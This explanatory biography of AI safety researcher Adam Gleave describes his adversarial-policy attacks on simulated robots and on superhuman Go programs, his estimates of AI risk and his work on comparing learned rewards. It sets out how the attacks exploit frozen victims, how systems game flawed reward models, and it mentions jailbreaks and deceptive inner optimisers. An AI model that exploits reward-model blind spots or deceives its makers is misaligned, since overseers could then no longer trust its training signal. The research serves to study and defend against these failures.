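# Adam Gleave: Career, Research and the Founding of FAR.AI

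## From Cambridge and trading firms to AI safety at Berkeley

Adam Gleave is a computer scientist and the co-founder and chief executive of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, or how to make advanced AI systems reliable and keep them from causing harm. He is best known for his work on adversarial policies, programs whose only skill is making one particular opponent fail. He and his colleagues used them first against simulated robots and later against Go programs that play better than any human. *The Times* and the *Financial Times* covered the Go result in February 2023. He has also developed methods for checking what a learned measure of success will teach a machine. His website lists board seats at three other AI safety organisations: the Safe AI Forum, the London Initiative for Safe AI and METR. In November 2025 the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences made him one of that year's 28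 AI2050 fellows (FAR.AI, *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*, 2025).

### Cambridge and finance

Gleave studied computer science at Cambridge from 2012 to 2015, earned a first-class degree, and stayed another year for a master's (MPhil) in advanced computer science. According to his CV, he ranked first of 80 students in the second year of his undergraduate degree and first of 31 in the MPhil.

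His publications from this period are about computer systems and text compression, not AI safety. *Firmament* (2016), written with Ionel Gog, Malte Schwarzkopf and others, is about cluster scheduling, or deciding which computer in a large data centre should run which job. A 2017 paper with Christian Steinruecken is about compressing text in Unicode, the standard encoding for the world's scripts. According to his profile on the website of the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, he also worked at Cambridge with Zoubin Ghahramani, a prominent machine learning researcher.

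In the summers of 2014 and 2015, Gleave interned at Jane Street, a firm that trades with its own money, first as a software developer and then as a trader working on a commodity strategy. From October 2016 to August 2017 he was a junior researcher at GSA Capital, a hedge fund that uses mathematical models to trade, where he developed a futures strategy that the fund used.

He had chosen finance partly to give the money away. At Cambridge he came across effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how people's time and money can do the most good. In its early years the movement encouraged "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. One of its organisations, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, described Gleave's case in *Studies of career change* while he was still an undergraduate. It reported that he had been considering finance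 or software, and moved towards finance because the higher pay would let him donate more. He expected to give £50,000 over the next three years, and credited the charity with 70% of his future donations. He said he had followed an "Ostrich approach" to helping others, since the usual ethical careers suited neither his abilities nor his interests.

80,000 Hours compiled that page to demonstrate its own influence and chose the cases that impressed it most, so the 70% deserves some caution. But the charity agreed the wording with each person before publishing. Gleave's intended recipients included organisations working to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. His CV lists a June 2015 *Telegraph* article, "The new high fliers giving it all away", among his press coverage.

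Gleave left the hedge fund after ten months. In *Can your career help change the world?*, an article for the *Wall Street Journal*, Varagur (2021) quotes him as saying that the job "wasn't directly addressing the problems I consider to be truly important." While at the fund, he had given part of his salary to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on risks such as advanced AI and pandemics. He then decided that he could work on AI himself instead of only paying others to do it, talked to people at 80,000 Hours, and enrolled at Berkeley. Varagur's account is short, dates from four years after the move, and does not report which argument or experience first convinced Gleave that AI was an important problem. It does show that the move changed his method more than his aim, since he was already funding work on the risks he went on to study.

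Gleave stayed involved in effective altruism during his doctorate. He won the movement's 2017 donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a random draw decides who allocates all of it. In *2017 donor lottery report*, Gleave (2018) explained how he chose the recipients, partly to guide other donors. In 2018 and 2019 he spent about two hours a week advising people for 80,000 Hours on research careers in AI. He also became a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, to which he had once donated, and with three to five others directed more than $6 million in grants. He dates the role from February 2020 to January 2022, but the fund's *September 2020* grants report describes him as a new manager that September, one of two people brought in to add expertise in AI safety.

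### The doctorate at Berkeley

Gleave was a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2017 to 2022. His adviser was Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence and founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Gleave did his research. Russell's central argument is that the usual way of building AI becomes dangerous as the machines improve. An engineer sets a fixed objective, and the machine pursues it without giving any weight to what the engineer forgot to include. CHAI works on alternatives, particularly machines that learn people's preferences from their behavior and remain uncertain about those preferences.

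A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the problem and most of the vocabulary. Its makers might train it by reinforcement learning, which means letting it try things in a room, scoring the results, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The formula for the score is called the reward function, and it might give one point for each gram of dust collected. The training produces a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that takes in the sensor readings and picks the next movement. But with this reward function, the robot can earn points forever by tipping its dust back onto the carpet and collecting it again.

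The makers could instead learn the score from people. They might show volunteers pairs of video clips of the robot, ask which performance was better, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the answers. This removes the need to write down a formula, but the reward model may have learned to reward rooms that look clean on video.

Gleave's thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, has two parts, one on rewards and one on policies. The first part starts from the fact that many different reward functions describe the same objective. If the robot gets two points per gram instead of one, every score changes but the best behaviour stays the same. Gleave groups such functions into equivalence classes. He studies what kinds of data about human preferences are enough to determine the right behaviour, how to measure the distance between two classes, and how to make a learned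 reward readable by drawing the simplest member of its class. The second part examines how an opponent can make a seemingly capable policy fail badly.

While working on his thesis, Gleave helped maintain software that other researchers use. Stable-Baselines3, which he wrote with Antonin Raffin and four others, is a library of reinforcement learning algorithms. Another library, imitation, provides methods for learning from human demonstrations and for learning rewards. Small differences in code can greatly change results in this field, so shared, tested implementations make experiments easier to compare. Together with an earlier version of Stable Baselines, the libraries have more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. This suggests wide interest, though starring a project takes less effort than citing it.

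As a teaching assistant, Gleave helped design a new Berkeley course, Safety and Control for AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level abilities across the board), and gave four of its lectures. His CV lists thirteen former students he supervised, several of whom went on to doctorates at Oxford, Cambridge, MIT or Berkeley. In a March 2024 essay, *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan recommend a doctorate as the default for most people entering the field, arguing that it has a better track record than most of the alternatives.

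Late in his PhD, Gleave received a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. He dates it to 2021, but Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) lists him in the class of April 2022, whose eleven members shared about $1.84 million over five years. Two of his former students, Erik Jenner and Lauro Langosco, were in the same class.

### What Gleave thought about AI risk in 2019

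On 27 August 2019, two years into his doctorate, Gleave gave an interview to AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, which published the transcript as *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019). The group was talking to people more optimistic than most of the AI safety community. Its interviewers, Asya Bergal and Robert Long, wanted to know whether it made sense to spend serious effort on reducing the risk from AI. (A year later, the Long-Term Future Fund announced Bergal and Gleave as new managers.) Gleave said it did, but called his case weaker than the one some colleagues would make.

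Part of that case was Gleave's view that AI researchers cared more about flashy results than careful engineering. Their systems could beat the best humans at narrow tasks with a precise objective, such as Go, but could also fail in surprising ways. Even aircraft designers, with their high safety standards, have accidents with new designs. He did not trust a field without those standards to solve its safety problems far enough ahead of time.

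There were also unsolved technical problems. One was how to convey what humans want to a machine. Another, more speculative, was the inner optimiser, a trained system that develops a goal different from the one its training rewarded. Few people worked on these problems, so he thought a handful more could make a large difference, especially if they drew in the rest of the field.

He then estimated how hard the problem might be. He gave about 10% to a view he associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, though he admitted his description was something of a caricature. On that view, any system not built from mathematical principles is unsafe, and the failures appear only when it is clever enough to do damage and is actively deceiving its makers. If this was true, he thought, probably nothing could be done. He gave another 20–30% to the possibility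 that ordinary research would solve the problem unless people were completely careless. That left 60–70% for scenarios in which safety work might change the outcome.

Bergal also asked how likely advanced AI, once built, would be to pose a significant risk of harm if no separate safety movement existed. Gleave answered 60–70%. He thought the figure might fall to 10–20% at best with dedicated effort, or to 30–40% if the safety community kept growing at its current pace. These are estimates of the chance that AI would pose a significant risk of harm, not of the chance of catastrophe. Earlier in the conversation, he had called himself reasonably optimistic that things would work out even without a safety community.

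His optimism rested mostly on doubts about the standard arguments. These tend to go from "there is a superintelligent AI whose goals differ from ours" to "humans die", and Gleave thought that nobody had properly explained how the first leads to the second. In his view, such a system would have to be smarter than all of humanity working against it, which is much harder than being smarter than any one person. People would also know a lot about how it worked, and it would start without property or legal protection. He allowed that civilisation might be more fragile than it looks, but said that if a brilliant and malevolent human could kill everyone, that threat would be worth working on too.

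He also expected many of the failures of advanced AI systems to show up earlier in weaker ones, at least to people who were looking, because he saw no particular reason for AI to improve in a sudden jump. And he thought it was a mistake to judge a future problem by present tools, because people would have much better AI techniques by the time they needed to solve it.

When Long asked how much each consideration counted, Gleave gave about 40% of the weight to his scepticism about the arguments for catastrophe, 20% to AI researchers solving the problems in their normal work, and 15–20% to people paying more attention as the problems came closer. He gave 10% to the MIRI scenario being unlikely and only 5% to the chance that the problems would become easier. His scepticism rested on a rule of thumb that a very big problem with little concrete evidence behind it often turns out not to exist. That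 is a reasonable starting point, but evidence quickly outweighs it, and Gleave was fairly specific about what would change his mind.

Gleave would have thought the problem much harder if someone had demonstrated an inner optimiser. He conceded that this might be an unfair demand, since the worry is that inner optimisers appear only in very advanced systems. More of an arms race between the United States and China would also have raised his concern, as would better arguments, by which he meant proofs or experiments rather than appeals to mathematical intuition. A major AI accident could have raised or lowered his concern, because it would reveal more technical risk but also make people take the risk seriously. He would have worried less if AI researchers had started working on the relevant problems of their own accord, or if human-level AI had come to seem further away.

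In the interview, Gleave gave only a 10–20% chance that small variations on the methods of 2019, plus more computing power, would lead to human-level AI. He thought deep learning was slowing down, and he named few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples, as one of its weak spots. Nine months later OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that came largely from making an existing design much bigger, and its most striking ability was few-shot learning. Gleave had said he would expect advanced AI sooner if something he had thought impossible turned out to be easy, and by that test GPT-3 was a reason to do so.

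Gleave also wanted evidence to guide his choice of research. In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he said he worried that people who try to design a safe human-level AI from scratch can drift into "very untethered research", because they have no such system to test their ideas on. He preferred problems that exist now and will probably still matter later, where other researchers and industry can tell him whether he is making progress. He had no objection to more theoretical work but did not think his own advantage lay there. He was most bothered by how his field tested its systems. Control engineers try to prove that a system will work under stated conditions, whereas reinforcement learning researchers, he told Filan, train a system and then look at whether it seems to behave. He wanted to test systems by searching for their worst-case behavior.

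## Attacks on game-playing AI: from simulated robots to superhuman Go

Gleave's search for worst-case behaviour began with simulated robots. Researchers already knew that changing a few pixels in the image a trained policy receives could ruin its performance, but few real attackers can change that image. A pedestrian, for example, can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot edit its camera feed. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) examined whether an opponent could do similar damage just by the way it moves. Gleave wrote the paper at Berkeley with Michael Dennis, Cody Wild, Neel Kant, Sergey Levine and his adviser Stuart Russell. They presented it in 2020 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

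### Robots that win by falling over

The method depends on holding the victim's policy fixed. The best move in a two-player game depends on the opponent, and an opponent that is still learning keeps changing. A frozen policy responds to a given situation with the same probabilities every time, so the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment.

In symbols, let s be the current state of the game, a the attacker's action and v the victim's. The odds of each possible next state s′ depend on all three. But a frozen victim picks v with fixed probabilities π(v | s), so the attacker can average over them:

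T_attack(s′ | s, a) = Σ_v π(v | s) · T(s′ | s, a, v)

The victim's action no longer appears on the left-hand side. The same step removes it from the attacker's reward, which leaves a one-player problem that any standard reinforcement learning method can tackle. The attacker only has to play against the victim many times, without seeing inside its network. Gleave and his co-authors thought it realistic to assume a fixed victim, because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it.

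Other researchers had already trained the victims by self-play (games against copies of themselves or past opponents) for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial one won 86% without standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without being touched. Similar behaviour worked in a penalty shootout. In sumo wrestling, where falling means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. This worked very well against one victim, but against two others the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents.

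To find out why the poses worked, the team blinded the runner by replacing its reading of the opponent's position with a constant. The blinded runner did worse against an ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but it beat the adversary 99% of the time. So the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Strange behavior alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

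As a defence, the team trained the victim further against its attacker. This cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but running the attack again produced a new adversary that beat the retrained victim at least as often as before. The new adversary won differently, by tripping the runner up. Gleave and his co-authors took this as a hopeful sign that retraining on a larger scale might eventually remove the weaknesses that depend on confusing the victim.

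### The attack on KataGo

The robots were far below human ability, so perhaps they were vulnerable only because they were not very good. KataGo, an open-source Go program first developed by David Wu, was a harder test. It plays far better than any human, and because Go is competitive, its training should already have punished exploitable play. Dennis inspired the project by constructing a board position that KataGo mishandled. The resulting paper was *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), with Tony Wang of MIT and Gleave as equal first authors. Wang invented the attack's search algorithm, and Gleave managed the project and wrote the core of the paper.

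KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before it plays, it also searches ahead through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. KataGo learned by playing itself. The attackers used much the same training process with three changes:

- The adversary played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
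- When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires the ability to run the network on any position, but not access to its internal weights.
- The adversary started from random play, which would lose every game against a strong opponent. The team therefore began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

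In the first successful attack, the adversary used 0.13% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Humans then agree which stones are "dead", meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting, but the computer rules in these games count whatever is still on the board. KataGo passed while a few of the adversary's dead stones were still in its territory. When the adversary passed too, the game ended and that territory did not count, so KataGo lost.

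Many Go players considered this a technicality. In a discussion of the early result on the forum LessWrong, titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, commenters pointed out that KataGo would have won under human rules. Some argued that it was behaving as its human users would want. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, questioned on Reddit whether KataGo could have learned from its training that it had to capture dead stones. Gleave replied there that the team had not changed KataGo's scoring rules. Pelrine later joined the project as its Go expert.

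Wang and colleagues respond in an appendix that KataGo had trained on several sets of rules, including these, and received the current rules as an input. They had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early to please human opponents. This fairly answers the charge of changing the rules, but the critics were right that the flaw was shallow. The attack no longer worked when KataGo used 32 visits per move, a tiny amount of search.

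The team then blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The old adversary lost every game, so they trained a new one, which made no progress for a while. Gleave recalled in a comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the team's 2023 summary for general readers, that they considered cancelling the run and kept it going partly because they had idle processors. A few days later the win rate rose sharply.

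Training the new adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move, which the team estimated to be much stronger than the best human players. Yet the adversary ranked at about the level of a novice on a public server, where it played more than 2,300 games.

### The ring

Stones of one colour connected along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points beside the group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. In a typical game, the adversary places a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with a chain of stones that eventually closes into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside, leaving it trapped between two sets of enemy stones and running out of liberties.

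KataGo could still escape with a simple move that a person who has played for a few months might find, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before it loses the ring and therefore the game.

Wu offered an explanation in the LessWrong discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours at each step. A natural way for such a network to count liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. This gives the right answer for a group that branches like a tree, but on a ring the total can include the same liberties repeatedly, so the group looks much safer than it is. Wu found that editing a position to break the ring usually removed the error, even when the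 rest of the fight stayed the same. He estimated that large rings in danger arise in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, too few for the network to learn a better method. He was more than 70% confident that this was the main reason.

Two other superhuman programs had the same flaw. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a novice-level player should win essentially no games. Tom Tseng, who ran these transfer experiments, became the lead author of the next paper.

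Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out its attack without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs. Pelrine's wins are stronger evidence of a shared weakness than the adversary's results, because he could adapt to each program, while the adversary predicted every opponent's moves as if it were playing KataGo.

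### Would more search or a patch fix it?

More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games against it at 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move every time. However, half a million visits were enough for it to find a winning move in eight of ten positions from games against an earlier adversary.

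From December 2022, Wu tried to patch KataGo against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training against a patched version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether a more determined effort to defend Go AIs could succeed. Tseng did most of the coding and ran most of the experiments, and Gleave, Pelrine and Wang jointly advised. The team tried three defences, aiming for a program that would not make game-losing mistakes a human would avoid and that an attacker could not beat with few resources.

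The first was Wu's patch, which by then had more than twice as much training. It stopped the original adversary completely. A new adversary then exploited an unrelated weakness with the "gift attack". KataGo gives away two stones in an exchange that requires it to capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules of Go forbid. The blunder is odd because KataGo's network is given the moves this rule forbids. Wu added examples of the gift attack and a newer ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, and the team beat a network from that May with a larger, oblong ring.

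For the second defence, the team put KataGo through nine rounds of an arms race, training it against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries, but not the last one or another that the team trained separately. All the attacks still used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside. A human would find the attacks about equally easy to defend against.

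The third defence addressed Wu's explanation. The team built a new Go program around a vision transformer, which lacks a convolutional network's built-in focus on neighbouring points. The program won two of three games against professionals, but the ring attack beat it too. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a vision transformer, won 2.5% of games when the program used little search. Convolutional networks are therefore not the sole cause. The result does not rule out the other half of Wu's explanation, that dangerous rings are too rare in self-play for a program to learn about them.

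| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, final adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
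| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence did give some protection. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program and won easily at 512 visits, but it almost always lost at 4,096. FAR.AI's summary, *Beyond the Board* (2024), also reports that the new attacks needed more computing power than attacks on an undefended KataGo.

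Defending against any one known attack took little computing power, and finding new attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that a faster way of generating varied attacks might make a full defence possible. They also propose training against a population of different opponents, or updating a program while someone is attacking it.

By 2025, the Go result was commonly cited. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites it and describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a policy fails without training an adversary, which could make attacks easier to find. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies a related idea to networks that predict the next move in a board game. An attacker chooses the legal moves most likely to make the network respond with an illegal one. Neither paper directly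 addresses whether KataGo is now safe. The most recent public test of its safety appears to be on the May 2024 network, so it remains unclear whether a new adversary could beat today's versions.

### From Go to AI in general

These experiments show that a program can be far better than any human on average and still lose to a weak opponent that has found a weakness in its play. Gleave told Scientific American, in *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), that his team had started calling such programs "typically superhuman". Wu used the phrase "superhuman on average".

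In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay written before the tests of the three defences, Gleave argues that advanced AI systems will probably be exploitable too, and that this threatens many plans for making them safe. Most of those plans use a helper system, such as a reward model, to train or check the main one. If a reward model has a blind spot, training will reward the main system for finding it. The KataGo adversary showed that a system need not be very sophisticated to find such a flaw.

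By this reasoning, the risk is high when the helper provides the training signal, and lower when the main system only imitates human examples or the helper only inspects a finished system. Gleave therefore prefers to look for safety methods that still work when the helper is flawed, which he calls fault-tolerant alignment. He also prefers this approach because many people already work on making systems robust and have made only modest progress.

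Gleave gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the robustness problem before transformative AI arrives, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. By "solve" he meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. He called the figures subjective. He hopes for a later solution partly because of the history of cryptography, in which codebreakers beat codemakers for a very long time before some modern ciphers withstood attack.

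Results from Go alone are not enough to support this argument. The programs in these experiments all learned in broadly the same way, mainly by playing themselves, and Gleave acknowledges in the essay that the results may not generalise. He responds that he chose Go because he expected it to be unusually hard to attack, and that image classifiers and language models had also proved vulnerable. He proposed looking for similar flaws in a strong chess program and in systems trained by other methods, and measuring whether robustness improves as fast as ability when systems grow. Those experiments would test the general claim better than another attack on KataGo.

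He went further in 2024, telling Scientific American that if researchers could not fix the problem in Go, they were unlikely to fix jailbreaks soon. Jailbreaks are prompts that get chatbots to ignore their safety training. The comparison is imperfect because the Go attackers could practise as much as they liked against a program that did not change, while a company can monitor its chatbot and change it.

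The sharpest disagreement was over the helpers. In the comments on the 2023 summary, one critic argued that training with a flawed reward model already works tolerably well. When the main system finds a flaw, people notice the bad behaviour and correct the reward model, though this takes more human feedback. Gleave mostly agreed for that case. At worst, he wrote, the system would bounce from one exploit to the next, "useless, but probably not that dangerous". But he thought the extra feedback could become a serious burden, and that the correction would fail once the work was too complex for people to judge. The best counterargument he could see was that a helper could recognise suspicious cases and answer "I don't know". He thought that might be much easier than full robustness, which he suspected was impossible.

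## Checking what a reward teaches: the DeepMind internships and later work on deception

Before he attacked KataGo, Gleave worked on flawed reward models during two research internships at the AI laboratory DeepMind. From May to October 2019, he worked with Jan Leike on how to tell whether a learned reward is correct. From January to May 2021, he worked with Geoffrey Irving on whether a reward model can indicate when its outputs are unreliable.

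Six months before the 2019 internship, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that learning reward functions from people could be a general way to make AI systems do what their users intend. The plan works only if the learned reward is right, which is hard to check because researchers usually learn a reward when they cannot write down the correct one.

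### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers usually checked a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy did. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) pointed out problems with this method. Training takes a lot of computation, and if the policy behaves badly, the fault may lie in the training rather than the reward. A policy can also behave well even when the learned reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome. In their conference slides, Gleave and colleagues argued for evaluating the reward directly, since the reward is what is learned.

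Gleave wrote the paper with Leike, Michael Dennis, Stuart Russell and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and it appeared at ICLR in 2021. Their method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), gives the distance between two reward functions as a number from 0 to 1, without training a policy. Simply subtracting one reward from the other would not work, because doubling every reward, for instance, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adjusts the reward for taking action a and moving from s to s′:

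R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot vacuum works in a flat where the corridor has a potential of 5 and every other room has a potential of 0. Ignoring discounting, the robot gains 5 points whenever it enters the corridor and loses 5 whenever it leaves. It therefore earns nothing by going back and forth, and a trip through the corridor to a dirty room is worth the same as it would be without the added points. In general, the extra terms cancel over a long run, except for one that depends only on where the robot started.

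EPIC's first step removes any shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is the average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping lowers the reward for one move out of s, it lowers the average reward for all moves out of s by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the change. The term with s′ does the same for the state the robot enters, and the last term removes any constant added to every reward.

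The second step takes a sample of transitions (moves from one state to the next), calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards, and turns it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Correlation ignores scale, so a doubled and reshaped copy of a reward has ρ = 1 and a distance of 0 from the original. The negated reward has ρ = −1 and a distance of 1. A pair with ρ = 0.5 has a distance of √(0.5/2) = 0.5. Two unrelated rewards, with ρ = 0, are about 0.71 apart, so the distance is not a percentage of error.

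Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits the damage. Suppose a policy is the best possible one for the learned reward B, while the true reward is A. The amount it loses, measured by A, is at most

16K‖A‖ · distance(A, B) / (1 − γ)

where ‖A‖ is the overall size of the true reward and K is larger when the sample neglects transitions that the best policies make. The bound applies even in environments that work differently from the one in the test. Its constants are too large for a practical estimate, but it does guarantee that the loss shrinks to zero as the distance does.

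### What the experiments found

On a small grid with a cliff, two rewards led to the same best route when every step went as planned. The usual check could have missed the difference between them, but their EPIC distance was 0.27. On slippery ground the best routes differed, because only one of the rewards made it worth staying well away from the edge.

The main experiment used a simulated maze in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. The team learned rewards from simulated feedback, measured how far each one was from the true reward, and trained new policies on each. They then repeated the training in a maze with the wall in a different place. Scores closer to zero are better.

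| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from true reward | Score in first maze | Score with wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from numerical ratings | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

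The rewards learned from demonstrations could easily have misled a researcher. The method that learns these rewards also trains a policy alongside each one, and those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the first maze. Only new policies, trained from scratch on the finished rewards, did badly.

The team also built a reward to fool EPIC, which matched the true reward everywhere except near a decoy spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Random movement and an expert's route both rarely pass the decoy, so EPIC gave a distance of 0.02 or less on samples from either one, although a policy trained on this reward scored −30.4. On a mixture of the two samples, the distance rose to 0.40. Any test that only observes a reward's outputs cannot detect errors in situations it never samples.

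A bigger obstacle is that EPIC needs a true reward for comparison, which rarely exists outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggested comparing several learned rewards with one another, since those that agree are more likely to be right. This helps less if they all learned from the same mistaken human judgements. Another option is to look inside the reward model, as Michaud, Gleave and Russell did in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). They found that learned rewards often relied on accidental features of the environment, but the existing tools also tended to highlight irrelevant changes in reward.

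### From EPIC to STARC

EPIC's standard form averages over moves between any two states, including impossible ones such as jumping through a wall. Gleave and colleagues chose this because a move that is impossible in training may become possible later. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues objected that this judges a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. Their alternative, DARD, accounts for how the environment works.

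*A General Framework for Reward Function Distances* (Jenner, Skalse and Gleave, 2022) then defined a broad family of distances that includes EPIC. Joar Skalse, a former student of Gleave's, led the next paper, *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which Gleave co-authored. It was meant to repair two gaps in EPIC's guarantees and was presented at ICLR in 2024.

EPIC's bound measures the loss relative to the size of the numbers in the reward function, but a loss matters in proportion to the gap between the best and worst possible policies. If the best policy scores 10 and the worst scores 9, losing one point is a complete failure, however large the individual rewards are. The EPIC distance can still be tiny in such a case.

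EPIC can also report a positive distance between two rewards that rank every policy identically. Suppose an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. A reward of 10 points for one room and nothing for the other is worth the same, on average, as a reward of 5 points for either. EPIC does not use these probabilities, so it can treat the two rewards as different.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) removes such differences along with shaping, then rescales the rewards and measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues proved that a small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case loss and that a large one guarantees a large worst-case loss, but only for a particular environment. Gleave and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that no distance could provide the second guarantee in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. STARC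 therefore gives a tighter guarantee than EPIC, but for one environment instead of many.

Skalse and colleagues tested the methods on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. STARC's distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. In a more complex simulation of a robot arm, STARC ranked four rewards in the expected order, but sampling noise produced a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance was 0. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) builds on EPIC to compare rewards when data on transitions are scarce.

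### Estimating a reward model's uncertainty

Two years before the online exchange about helpers that answer "I don't know", Gleave had tried to build something similar during his internship with Irving. By then researchers were using reward models to train language models, which sometimes learned to produce high-scoring gibberish. A reward model that estimated its own uncertainty might prevent this, and could also save labour by showing which examples people most needed to judge. Gleave and Irving (2022) calculated in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that 100,000 human comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

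They trained an ensemble of reward models to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. Each model started from the same language model but had a new, randomly set final layer and its own random selection of the training data. If the models disagreed about a pair of summaries, that suggested they had not learned enough to judge it. More data could help in that case, but not when people themselves are split on which summary is better.

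Gleave and Irving let the ensemble choose 4,096 comparisons for human labels from a set of almost 93,000. None of the selection methods they tried did significantly better than picking at random. To find out why, they ran a test with artificial labels, where they knew each prediction's exact error. The correlation between this error and the disagreement among ensemble members was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, which explains about 13% of the variation in error.

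A similar method had often worked for simulated robots and Atari games, where researchers trained each model from scratch. Gleave and Irving suspected that their own ensemble members were too alike because all had started from the same language model. If so, staying close to an existing model, which reduces the amount of human data needed, also leaves the members with the same blind spots. They suggested training several language models separately, which would be expensive. They tested only ensembles, and only on summarisation, so the result does not rule out other ways of measuring uncertainty.

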